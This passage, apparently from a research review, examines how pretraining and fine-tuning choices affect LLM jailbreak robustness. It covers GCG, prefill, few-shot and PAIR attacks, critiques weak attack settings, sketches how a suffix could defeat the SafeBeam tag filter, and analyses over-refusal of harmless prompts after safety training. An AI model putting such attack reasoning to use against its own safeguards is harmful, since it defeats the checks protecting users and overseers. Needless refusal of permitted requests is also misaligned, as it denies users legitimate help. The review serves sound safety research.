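After pretraining, every model received instruction tuning that included refusals and the WildJailbreak prompts. All of them then almost never gave harmful answers to the plain requests in four standard benchmarks. The differences appeared only after the researchers fine-tuned the models again, on school mathematics problems.

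| Pretraining data | ASR on plain requests after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| … plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| … plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| … plus moral education | 20.0% |
| … plus warning tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

These figures measure how well refusals survive harmless fine-tuning. The tests did not search for adversarial suffixes, so the fall from 38.8% to 8.4% is not evidence of resistance to optimized attacks. The last step changed the decoding method as well as the pretraining data.

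Filtering alone made the models slightly worse on this test. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies the timing of these changes, but it also reports that pretraining only on safe text produced the least safe base models under ordinary sampling.

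O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of the models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on ordinary data and one on filtered data. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. It was much more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, which show the model examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before making the real request. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering can durably remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the data, but not a general willingness to comply. The result fits that idea, but it comes from one pair of small models. Their judge also combined willingness and correctness into one score, so it's unclear which of the two changed.

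They also tried universal GCG on the two models and found that it worked poorly on both, even after they tuned it. However, they list only five iterations, with 32 training examples and a search width of 256. If an iteration is one round of the usual search, GCG could have replaced at most five tokens of its starting text and tried at most 1,280 candidates. The original GCG experiments used 500 rounds with a batch of 512, which allows up to 256,000 candidates. A search this weak can't establish that either model resists GCG, let alone that filtering makes no difference.

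*Safety Pretraining* also produced a public model, SafeLM. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) attacked SafeLM with GCG and compared it with their own baseline, a model of the same size and design that had ordinary pretraining and safety fine-tuning. They first counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. They then used GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether each answer complied with the harmful request.

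| Requests and scoring rule | Baseline | SafeLM |
|---|---|---|
| DirectHarm4, no refusal phrase | 89.9% | 79.5% |
| DirectHarm4, harmful according to GPT-5.4-mini | 21.2% | 24.9% |
| AdvBench, no refusal phrase | 33.9% | 55.6% |
| AdvBench, harmful according to GPT-5.4-mini | 35.7% | 23.6% |

For each set of requests, SafeLM looks better under one scoring rule and worse under the other, but the rule under which it looks better differs between the two sets. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because SafeLM was trained on six times as many tokens, had different fine-tuning, and refused more harmless requests. Still, if filtering and rewriting gave strong protection against GCG, SafeLM should have done better.

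### Models that have read toxic text

Removing harmful text from the pretraining data could be a mistake if models need to recognize such text in order to avoid it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding toxic text. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus text from the forum 4chan, which made up 0% to 25% of the total.

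Their reasoning concerns how a network stores concepts. When it has more concepts to represent than dimensions to store them in, some of their directions must overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept i as

entanglement(i) = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. In a toy network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. If the same is true of toxicity in a language model, more toxic text should make it easier to suppress toxicity without disturbing anything else. In the real models, simple classifiers reading the activations did become slightly better at detecting toxic text when the training data included 4chan.

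To suppress toxicity, the researchers used activation steering, which shifts a model's activations in a chosen direction as it generates text. They steered 30 attention heads at three strengths. Without steering, the model trained with 10% toxic data was more toxic than the clean one, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on prompts from the Toxigen dataset. With strong steering, it was much less toxic, scoring 2.6 against 19.8.

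They then ran GCG with 200 requests from AdvBench. The table also gives each model's loss on ordinary web text; a higher loss means worse predictions.

| Pretraining data | Steering | GCG success rate | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 80% | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | None | 82% | 2.62 |
| Clean | Strong | 46% | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 38.5% | 3.23 |

Toxic pretraining data did not help on its own. With steering, the model pretrained on toxic text did 7.5 points better, or 15 requests out of 200. If the two results are treated as independent samples, that difference has a standard error of about 4.9 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 17, so it is within sampling error. A request-by-request comparison might be more precise if both tests used the same 200 requests, but the paper reports only totals.

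Steering's 34-point effect on the clean model is too large to be sampling error. But Li, Chen and colleagues do not state whether GCG computed its gradients with steering on. If GCG searched the unsteered model, the attack on the steered model was in effect a transfer attack. In the Purple Problem, such a mismatch made Llama-2-Chat look far more robust than it was. They also do not report the number of search steps, the suffix length or the judge.

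Damage to the model could also explain part of the gap. Strong steering raised the loss much more for the model trained on toxic text, and a model that writes worse text may also give less harmful help. With medium steering, the toxic-data model had a loss of 2.85, close to the 2.88 of the clean model with strong steering, so comparing those two would have been fairer. In that comparison, the toxic-data model does much better on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8, where lower is better) but not on a second set of prompts (14.3 against 13.3). The researchers did not run GCG with medium steering.

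### Harmful answers from safe text

Even a perfect filter for harmful statements might leave a model able to work out harmful answers. To study this, Li, Tang and colleagues built MedSafetyWorld, a world of invented drugs and their effects. This let them control exactly which facts a model read, which isn't possible with ordinary web text.

In this world, stating that a drug causes heart failure is harmless, because patients need to know about side effects, but naming a drug in answer to a question about how to cause heart failure is harmful. The researchers pretrained models with 135 million parameters on several versions of the data, taught them to refuse the harmful questions, and then ran a prefill attack. Complying was not enough for the attack to count as successful; the model also had to name a correct drug.

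| Pretraining data | Prefill ASR | ASR after harmless fine-tuning | Accuracy on permitted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | 73.5% |
| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% | not given here |
| All statements about unsafe effects removed | near zero | near zero | 53.9% |
| Harmful statements removed, safety reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

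The first filter removed every statement that went from a dangerous effect to a drug, but left the drugs' side effects in place. The model could learn from safe examples how to go from an effect back to its cause, then apply this to the side effects to answer harmful questions whose answers it had never read in that form. A filter that looks for harmful instructions in real web text could fail in the same way, though the experiment can't show how often, since real instructions are usually far more complicated than the name of a drug.

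The stricter filter removed the facts that the attacks depended on, and the attacks stopped working. Accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%, but some of those questions were about side effects, which the filter had made impossible to answer. If the test gave equal weight to its three kinds of permitted question, and the model had been equally good at each, losing the side-effect questions alone would have cut accuracy to about 49%. The filter may therefore have done little damage to the rest of the model's knowledge. The loss would still matter in medicine, because the facts that could help a poisoner are also needed to keep patients safe.

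### Safety reflections

The last row of the table uses Safety Reflection Pretraining, the method that *Beyond Safe Data* proposes. The researchers split pretraining documents into segments of up to about 100 words, and a small safety classifier supplies a short verdict after each one. The text ends after an "unsafe" verdict, so the model learns to stop there. Fine-tuning uses the same format. The model first gives a verdict on the user's request, then checks its own answer as it writes.

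For the main experiment, Li, Tang and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They also trained versions with reflections at only one stage, which are needed to isolate the effect of pretraining. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of answers without a refusal phrase and the second is the share that GPT-5.4-mini judged harmful.

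| Stage with reflections | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench | Prefill attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% / 21.2% | 33.9% / 35.7% | 91.9% / 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 89.4% / 22.4% | 68.8% / 60.2% | 91.1% / 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.2% / 4.9% | 20.6% / 7.4% | 31.2% / 17.7% |
| Both | 7.9% / 2.9% | 3.4% / 1.6% | 10.9% / 7.5% |

The full method did far better than SafeLM under both scoring rules, but most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Adding reflections to pretraining reduced the share of harmful answers under GCG by another 2 percentage points on DirectHarm4 and 6 on AdvBench. Reflections in pretraining alone did not help, and on AdvBench the result was much worse than without them.

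The extra benefit from pretraining is plausible. In a separate test, the model with reflections at both stages recognized 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the model that learned them only in fine-tuning, and the advantage under attack appeared in models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. The exact size of the benefit is less certain. In smaller models, the researchers set the maximum distance between reflections to 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 words, and the share of harmful answers under GCG on DirectHarm4 was 4.4%, 29.8%, 24.2% and 6.4%, respectively. There is no obvious reason for 1,000 words to work almost as well as 100 when 200 works so badly, so chance differences between training runs or GCG searches may be large, and could easily explain a 2-point difference.

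A bigger concern is that the paper describes GCG in its usual form, with no objective aimed at the model's verdict on whether the request is safe, and gives no number of steps. A model trained with reflections begins with that verdict, and everything afterwards depends on it. An adapted attack would try to make the model judge the request safe and keep later verdicts safe as well. That may be harder than an ordinary jailbreak, because the model checks itself repeatedly. But optimized text can change safety verdicts, as the best attack in *Claudini* did when it made a dedicated safety classifier label many harmful messages as safe.

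One version of the prefill attack in MedSafetyWorld targeted the verdict directly by supplying the word "safe" at the start of the answer. It succeeded 44.2% of the time when the model had learned reflections only in fine-tuning, and 7.6% when it had also learned them in pretraining. This is the best evidence that pretraining makes the reflections harder to bypass. But it comes from a tiny model in an artificial world, and supplying one word is a much simpler attack than searching for a suffix.

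Reflections also leave the harmful knowledge in place, as fine-tuning the 1.7-billion-parameter model showed. When the developer mixed about 30 of its own safety examples into a customer's data and prompted the model to begin with a verdict, attacks succeeded 0% of the time after harmless fine-tuning and 7% of the time after harmful fine-tuning. Without those two precautions, the rates rose to 20.75% and 79.5%. Nobody can enforce the precautions once the weights are public.

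## Does the order or timing of safety training matter?

The self-checking models in *Beyond Safe Data* did somewhat better when the checks were in the pretraining text than when they were added only in fine-tuning. A developer might therefore get more resistance to jailbreaks from the same safety data by changing when it appears in training. Two papers from 2026 report such gains, both tested with the GCG attack. One sorts preference pairs from easy to hard, and the other changes how far into pretraining the safety data begins.

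### Curriculum learning

Developers normally shuffle their training examples. In curriculum learning, they present the examples in order of difficulty instead, usually starting with the easiest. Designing a curriculum means choosing a measure of difficulty, an order, and a pace (how much training to do at each level), as *Level Up* (2026) explains.

Training on easy examples before hard ones has a mixed record with neural networks, although it is appealing because people learn this way. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic and logic puzzles whose difficulty they could control exactly. They compared shuffled training with easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules, using the same number of updates for each. No schedule consistently beat shuffling. On the longest arithmetic problems, for example, a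 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 87% with either shuffled or easy-to-hard training.

In other results, the best order depends on the task. In *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026), an easy-to-hard order did best on Sudoku (20.5%, against 16.4% for random order), but random order did best on programming (60.7%, against 58.0%). *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that sorting text by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question grammar by about 9 points, while sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on superlatives by about 14 points. An order that doesn't improve arithmetic could therefore still affect safety.

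Many curricula start with a small pool of easy examples and gradually enlarge it, which changes the amount of data in use as well as its order. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, 2020) separated the two effects by enlarging the pool in random order. This worked as well as the real curricula or better, which suggests that any benefit came from the growing pool. But easy-to-hard order helped when training time was short or the data was noisy.

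### Sorting preference pairs

Kumar and colleagues applied a curriculum to DPO. They started from abliterated versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, so nearly all the refusals they measured had to come from the new training.

They first cleaned two public preference datasets, in which the preferred answer is often unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred answer is only the less harmful of the two, and GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of preferred answers unsafe. In HH-RLHF, the rejected answer was often just less helpful, and 87.2% of rejected answers were safe. Only 10,931 of 92,840 pairs had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. All the methods compared used the cleaned data, so the cleaning can't explain the differences between them.

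To score the difficulty of a pair, Kumar and colleagues had the abliterated model answer the prompt once. A small text encoder then turned that answer, the safe answer and the unsafe answer into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar when texts have similar content. The score is

m = cos(model's answer, safe answer) − cos(model's answer, unsafe answer),

where cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, equal to 1 when they point in the same direction. If the model's answer has a similarity of 0.7 to the safe answer and 0.4 to the unsafe one, m is 0.3 and the pair counts as easy. With similarities of 0.3 and 0.8, m is −0.5 and the pair counts as hard. The score is rough, because it depends on a single random answer and on an encoder that reads at most 256 tokens.

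The training method, Staged-Competence, sorts the pairs by this score and divides them into three equal buckets. It trains on the easy bucket first, then the middle one, then the hard one. Within each bucket it starts with the easiest pairs and adds harder ones, using the schedule

c(t) = √[(1 − c₀²) × t/T + c₀²],

where c(t) is the share of the bucket in use at step t of T, and c₀ is 0.01. About half of the bucket is in use after a quarter of the steps, and 71% after half of them.

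The method also changes what DPO compares the model with. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the model, called the reference, and rewards the model for preferring the safe answer more strongly than the reference does. For one pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(βΔ),

where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant (0.1 here), and Δ is how much further the log-probabilities of the safe and unsafe answers have moved apart than in the reference. Standard DPO uses the starting model as the reference throughout. Staged-Competence replaces the reference with the current model at the end of each stage.

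### What the GCG results measure

Averaged over three training runs, GCG attacks succeeded less often after Staged-Competence than after standard DPO. The success rate was 10.4% rather than 23.6% for Llama, 13.4% rather than 31.6% for Qwen, and 2.7% rather than 16.4% for Yi.

The attack used 398 HarmBench requests, with a 20-token suffix and a 500-step search for each. Kumar and colleagues computed the suffixes on the original safety-trained models, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, and reused them on the models trained from abliterated versions. Low success rates in these transfer attacks don't show that a new search would fail. The suffixes also targeted refusals that abliteration had removed before the new training began.

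The suffixes may have had very little effect. An earlier version of the experiment, with one training run per method, also has results for plain requests. The table shows the average share of harmful answers on three sets of plain requests, followed by the GCG success rate. "Easy to hard" changes only the order. "Growing pool" adds harder pairs gradually but keeps one stage and one reference. "Stages" uses three buckets and updates the reference, but shuffles the pairs within each bucket.

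| Training | Llama: plain / GCG | Qwen: plain / GCG | Yi: plain / GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (abliterated model) | 91.8% / 67.6% | 88.7% / 68.8% | 72.9% / 67.1% |
| Standard DPO | 23.6% / 23.6% | 32.9% / 26.9% | 8.8% / 11.8% |
| Easy to hard | 12.2% / 17.8% | 25.7% / 26.1% | 3.3% / 6.8% |
| Growing pool | 14.6% / 15.6% | 33.4% / 27.6% | 3.2% / 5.0% |
| Stages | 17.1% / 17.1% | 23.0% / 24.1% | 4.5% / 5.0% |
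| Staged-Competence | 11.4% / 8.3% | 4.0% / 8.3% | 1.7% / 1.5% |

After training, the GCG rates are close to the plain rates for every method. The two figures in a cell aren't directly comparable because the plain requests came from other benchmarks, and HarmBench requests may be harder to answer harmfully. But if the suffixes had no effect, the GCG results show only that Staged-Competence taught the models to refuse more harmful requests, not that it taught them to resist an optimized attack. Teaching them to refuse more would still be a useful result, since the three sets of plain requests differed noticeably from the training prompts. Running the 398 HarmBench requests without suffixes would have taken little compute and shown whether the suffixes had any effect.

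### Attacks on the trained models

The appendix has better evidence from three attacks that searched for jailbreaks against each trained model directly. BEAST builds a suffix one token at a time, keeping the most promising versions. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request after each refusal. The third attack changes a suffix at random and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply agreeably.

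Every attack had a lower average success rate against Staged-Competence than against standard DPO, on every model. The most striking result was for random search on Yi, where the rate fell from 38.3% to 5.8%, or from 46 successes to 7 in 120 attempts (40 requests on each of three trained copies). A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, and poor transfer of suffixes can't explain it.

The other models improved less. The average success rate over all five attacks fell from 33.6% to 22.7% for Llama and from 48.0% to 31.2% for Qwen, but those averages include the transferred GCG suffixes and a prefill attack, whose success rates both fell sharply. If the prefill attack's contribution is roughly estimated from the earlier single runs, the average for the three direct attacks probably fell by 10 points or less for Llama and Qwen, compared with about 25 for Yi. Ten points is four requests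 out of 40. Under PAIR on Llama, the difference between the two methods was smaller than the variation between training runs.

The searches were also small. The random search had 80 rounds of 16 candidates, so it tried at most 1,280 suffixes per request, while the original GCG experiments could try 256,000. It ran only once per request, and Kumar and colleagues say a larger search would probably succeed more often. BEAST also used a weak target, an opening that did not name the subject of the request.

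The three training runs give some protection against a lucky result because they show how much the outcome varies when the developer repeats the training. But Kumar and colleagues ran each attack only once on each trained copy, so the reported spread doesn't show separately how much repeating the attack's search would change the result.

### Order, repetition or distance

Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from the easy-to-hard order. In the single-run table, order alone lowered the GCG rate by 5.8 points for Llama and 5.0 for Yi. For Qwen, order alone lowered it by only 0.8 points, while the full method lowered it by 18.6.

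Replacing the reference model could explain part of the gain. Standard DPO weights each pair's gradient by 1 − σ(βΔ), which falls from 0.5 at the start, when Δ is zero, to 0.018 once Δ reaches 40 (with β = 0.1). Making the current model the new reference resets Δ to zero and the weight to 0.5, so the model can keep moving away from where it began. *sDPO* (2024) had already used this approach for general preference training, dividing the data into chunks and using the model from each step as the reference for the next.

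*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which trains models that process images, derives the cumulative effect. If each stage reaches its ideal solution, the final model is

π_N ∝ π₀ × exp[(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / β],

where π₀ is the starting model and r₁ to r_N are the rewards learned at each stage. Three stages that all learned the same reward would have the same effect as one stage with β divided by three. Real stages use different pairs and stop before the ideal solution, but the formula shows why holding β at 0.1 for every method doesn't make them equally strong.

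Several of the measurements fit this explanation. Staged-Competence widened the average gap between the log-probabilities of safe and unsafe answers by about 2.5 times, with jumps at the stage boundaries. Kumar and colleagues attribute the jumps to the new level of difficulty, but the reference model also changes at those boundaries. The share of test pairs in which the model gave the safe answer a higher probability rose only slightly, from 88.9% with standard DPO to 90.0% for Llama, and by less than three points for the other two models. So the training mostly strengthened preferences that the models would have learned with standard DPO.

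However, updating the reference isn't enough by itself. The "stages" method also updates it, but Qwen's GCG rate was still 24.1%, compared with 8.3% for Staged-Competence. The two methods differ only in how they choose pairs within a stage.

That choice affects how often pairs appear as well as their order, because the easiest pairs are available from the start. If the method draws evenly from the pool, a pair at position d in its bucket (from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest) appears about 2(1 − d) times as often as in shuffled training. Over five passes through the data, the model would see the easiest pairs about ten times and a pair at 0.9 about once, instead of five times each. The extra robustness could come from repeating the pairs on which the starting model already leaned toward the safe answer, whatever their order.

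The gain also depends on the amount of training data. Qwen trained with Staged-Competence on half the pairs gave harmful answers to 46.0% of plain requests, compared with 32.9% for standard DPO on all the pairs. With all the pairs, the Staged-Competence rate was 4.0%. On a larger and noisier dataset, Staged-Competence easily beat standard DPO with half the data.

### Suppression beyond the first words

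To see whether the training affected more than the opening of an answer, Kumar and colleagues took 200 unsafe answers and measured how much less likely each token had become:

δ(t) = log p_before(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) − log p_after(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}).

Here x is the request and y_t is the token at position t of the unsafe answer. If a token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1, δ is 1.6. Over the first 128 tokens, the total δ was about three times larger after Staged-Competence than after standard DPO, and the difference continued well past the opening of the answer.

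This could help explain why prefill attacks worked less often after Staged-Competence. In the single runs on Qwen, attacks that supplied the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer succeeded 16.2% of the time after Staged-Competence, compared with 51.7% after standard DPO.

But DPO trains a model to make unsafe answers less likely, and the test used unsafe answers from the same dataset as the training. The larger total is another sign that the model moved further from its starting point. A threefold increase is roughly what would happen if each of the three stages moved the model as far as standard DPO does in total. The measurement also used no adversarial suffix, so it doesn't test whether the suppression survives one.

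### Testing the curriculum

Kumar and colleagues have shown that their full method makes abliterated models refuse more harmful requests than standard DPO does with the same data, and that it helps against several modest attacks. On Yi, the improvement under direct attack is large. The paper reports near-zero refusals of harmless prompts on the XSTest benchmark, so a general rise in refusals is not the obvious explanation. Kumar and colleagues have not proven that difficulty is responsible for the improvement, or that the models would resist a determined search for jailbreaks.

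It is also unclear whether the method helps a model that already has safety training, which is the case most developers care about. Kumar and colleagues repeated the training on the original Llama, Qwen and Yi models, but these already refused nearly every plain request, so there was little room to improve. The largest change was on SORRY-Bench for Llama, from 6.7% to 3.8%. The paper reports no jailbreak attacks on these models, though such attacks might have revealed a difference.

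One experiment could test both whether difficulty order matters and how strong the defense is. Researchers would shuffle the difficulty scores among the pairs and run Staged-Competence otherwise unchanged, with the same stages, reference updates, growing pool and uneven repetition. The stages would then no longer reflect difficulty. This extends the control that Wu used to DPO. Researchers would then run new GCG searches directly against the models trained with real scores, shuffled scores and standard DPO, and also test each model on the same requests without suffixes. If the real scores produced more robust models than the shuffled ones, the difficulty order would explain the difference. If both did equally well, developers could skip the scoring and keep the rest of the method.

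### Starting safety data later in pretraining

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini and colleagues) compares putting warning tags for harmful text in the pretraining data with using them only in instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on mathematics, models that had the tags in pretraining gave harmful answers to about 8% of plain requests, compared with about 30% for models that had them only in instruction tuning. But the early group also had more tagged text and a different pretraining history, and the test used no optimized attacks.

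Sam and colleagues studied timing more closely, again with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on 600 billion tokens and introduced the safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. Until then, they trained the models only on text rated safe. The safety data was the rewritten pages, refusal dialogues, moral lessons and warning tags from *Safety Pretraining*.

They then ran GCG directly on each model for 500 steps. With ordinary decoding, where the model picks each token from its ten most likely choices, the timing made no noticeable difference to how easily GCG jailbroke the models. But with SafeBeam, the decoding method that uses the warning tag, the models that started on safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining were significantly more robust than the others.

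A delayed start improved safety on plain requests under standard decoding, especially after further fine-tuning on mathematics, but it improved robustness to GCG only with SafeBeam. The paper's discussion says that a delayed start can improve robustness both "under standard decoding and against adversarial jailbreaks", which readers could easily take to mean that it improves robustness to jailbreaks under standard decoding.

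The amount of safety data also varied with the timing. Models that used the mixture containing safety data from the start of pretraining saw 600 billion tokens of it, those that switched to it at 20% saw 480 billion, and those that switched at 60% saw 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing matters separately because more safety data didn't consistently make models safer. Quantity could still have an effect, though, if the best amount is somewhere in the middle. Isolating the effect of timing would require training each model on the same number of tokens from the safety mixture, at different points in pretraining.

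### An attack that ignored the filter

SafeBeam works on several versions of an answer at once and looks only one token ahead for the warning tag. It drops the riskier half of the candidates, then keeps the most likely of the rest. Sam and colleagues used ten versions and answers of up to 256 tokens.

The GCG search optimized suffixes to make the model begin with the word "Sure", not to lower the probability of the warning tag. A suffix could therefore fully achieve this objective and still fail against the filter. The one-word target was weak even against ordinary decoding, and Zou and colleagues had rejected such short targets in 2023. If the search was too weak to reveal a difference between the models, finding none under ordinary decoding is also weak evidence about whether timing matters.

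An attacker who knew about SafeBeam would look for a suffix that makes harmful text less likely to trigger the tag. The filter might be vulnerable to this because it ranks candidates against one another and has no fixed limit, so it keeps half of them even if all are harmful. Suppose a harmful continuation has a tag probability of 30% and a refusal has 10%, so the filter tends to drop the harmful one. A suffix that lowered the harmful continuation's probability to 5% would make the filter tend to drop the refusal instead. Whether such suffixes exist for these models is unknown, but optimized text has fooled other safety classifiers.

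There is another reason to suspect that the result depends on the attack. Models trained with safety data from the start were best at distinguishing safe from harmful text, and SafeBeam worked best on them in the tests without GCG. Sam and colleagues suggest that early training gives the tag a more reliable meaning. By that reasoning, the same models should also have done best with SafeBeam under GCG, but models given safety data later did better, which Sam and colleagues call surprising. Suffixes optimized only for "Sure" may by chance have disturbed the tag more in some models than in others.

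The most useful next experiment would be to attack the existing models again with SafeBeam switched on, using a target that names the harmful request and a second objective that keeps the tag unlikely throughout the start of the answer. Researchers would give every model the same number of steps and restarts, and check that the attack could defeat SafeBeam on at least one of them. If the models with a delayed start still resisted better, that would be good evidence that the timing of safety data can strengthen this kind of filter. The experiment wouldn't require new pretraining, which took 32 H100 processors about a week for each model.

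## When a lower attack success rate is only more refusal

A model can resist a GCG suffix without detecting that the request is harmful. The suffix is a string of 20 nonsense tokens. Such strings rarely appear in ordinary messages, so a model could block the attack by refusing every message that contains one. It would then also refuse a request for a soup recipe with the same string attached. The attack success rate covers only harmful requests, so it can't distinguish a model that detects harm better from one that refuses unusual text more often.

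Safety training could easily teach this kind of suspicion. Many jailbreaks use long role-play prompts, and if the training data pairs every such prompt with a refusal, the model can do well in training by refusing role play in general, including requests from harmless users.

### Refusal as detection

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes. To apply it to refusals, suppose that every request arouses some degree of suspicion in the model, which refuses whenever the suspicion passes a threshold. Harmful requests arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

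d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused).

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. It is about −1 for 16%, 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about 2 for 97.7%. A model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones therefore has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. If its refusal threshold drops until it refuses 97.7% of harmful requests, it will also refuse 50% of harmless ones, and d′ will still be 2. If every harmful request it doesn't refuse counts as a successful attack, the ASR has fallen from 16% to 2.3%, although the model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

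A second number, the criterion, measures where the threshold lies:

c = −½ × [z(share of harmful requests refused) + z(share of harmless requests refused)].

A lower c means that the model refuses more readily. In the example, it falls from 0 to −1.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured both d′ and c for 13 models. They kept the requests fixed and varied which of eight things the system prompt told the model to prioritize, such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification. When told to prioritize refusing rather than answering, all 13 models refused more readily, and their average c fell from 0.553 to 0.302. For a model with a d′ of 2.3, that drop would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 72% to 80%, and of harmless ones from 4.4% to 7.3%.

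More detailed system prompts made models readier to refuse, but they had a smaller and less consistent effect on how well models told harmful requests from harmless ones. That ability, measured by d′, depended mostly on the model. The three closed models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so their individual results are rough. The experiment changed only the models' instructions, but safety training, which changes their weights, can move the refusal threshold in the same way.

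### Training on the hardest jailbreaks

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) reports both rates for models before and after safety training. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 5,000 harmful jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak 64 times each, and three safety classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful. They kept the 2,388 prompts that produced harmful answers sometimes but not always, and fine-tuned the model on the half that did so most often. Each training prompt was paired with one of the model's own answers that the classifiers had judged harmless.

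On WildJailbreak's test prompts, the attack success rate fell from 11.5% to 2.1%. But the refusal rate rose from 22.4% to 83.8% on harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, and from 4.5% to 32.0% on plain harmless prompts.

To reduce these refusals, Gupta and colleagues trained "mixed" versions on the harmful prompts alternated with an equal number of harmless ones that looked like jailbreaks. They also trained versions on a random half of the harmful prompts, and controls on only plain harmless prompts. They repeated everything with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

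The paper doesn't report d′, but we can estimate it roughly from the paper's figures if we count every answer not judged harmful as a refusal. For the original 8B model, this gives z(88.5%) − z(22.4%) = 1.20 + 0.76 = 1.96. In the table, "refused" is the share of harmless, jailbreak-like prompts that the model refused, and the control is the model trained on the same number of prompts as the mixed versions.

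| Training | 8B: ASR | 8B: refused | 8B: d′ | 3B: ASR | 3B: refused | 3B: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 1.96 | 20.1% | 14.3% | 1.90 |
| Plain harmless prompts (control) | 13.6% | 30.5% | 1.61 | 15.7% | 15.2% | 2.03 |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.05 | 1.1% | 90.0% | 1.01 |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 1.07 | 0.9% | 91.4% | 1.00 |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 1.66 | 3.4% | 66.2% | 1.41 |
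| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 1.94 | 6.8% | 52.4% | 1.43 |

Training only on the hardest jailbreaks made the 8B model much worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. By the same formula, the original model could have reached an ASR of 2.1% just by lowering its refusal threshold, and would then have refused about 53% of the harmless prompts, compared with 83.8% for the trained model.

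The mixed version with a random half did about as well as the original model would have with a lower threshold for refusing. To reach the same attack success rate (ASR) of 7.9%, the original would have had to refuse about 29% of the harmless prompts, and the mixed version refused 30.0%. So the training made the model refuse more without making it better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. On prompts from another dataset, WildGuardMix, the mixed version did worse than the original on both measures. The ASR rose from 3.2% to 4.4%, and refusals of harmless, jailbreak-like prompts rose from 20.2% to 39.8%.

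In the control, fine-tuning the 8B model on harmless prompts alone reduced d′ to 1.61. The random mixed version did better than this, so jailbreak data may have offset some of the damage from fine-tuning. The 3B results don't support this explanation, because both mixed versions fell far below the control's d′ of 2.03.

The estimates also change the interpretation of one of the paper's main results. In the mixed versions, training on the hardest half gave an ASR about 3 points lower than training on a random half, on both models. But the models trained on the hardest half also refused more harmless prompts, and d′ was lower for the 8B model and nearly the same for the 3B one. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the hardest prompts is a tradeoff, and that ASR alone is the wrong comparison.

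Counting every non-harmful answer as a refusal is the weakest part of these estimates. Instead of refusing, a model can misunderstand a request, change the subject or write something unusable. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) describes an audit of 200 answers in Chinese and Hindi that a judge had labelled non-harmful. Of these, 40.0% were genuine refusals, and in 51.5% the model either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. Such failures are probably less common when Llama 3 answers in English.

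The approximation is unlikely to explain the large fall in d′ on the 8B model, from 1.96 to 1.05. The original model would have had a d′ as low as 1.05 only if it had refused about 61% of the harmful prompts and answered another 27% or so harmlessly. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. The refusal rates match multiples of 1/210, which suggests a test set of 210 harmless prompts. With that many prompts, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.1, which is far smaller than the fall but too large to distinguish 1.96 from 1.94.

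The models learned from a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and were tested on similar ones, with no optimized attack, so these results don't measure incidental robustness. But a lower success rate for GCG suffixes could also reflect only more refusal, and this would be harder to notice because the usual over-refusal tests contain nothing that resembles a GCG suffix.

### What the usual tests contain

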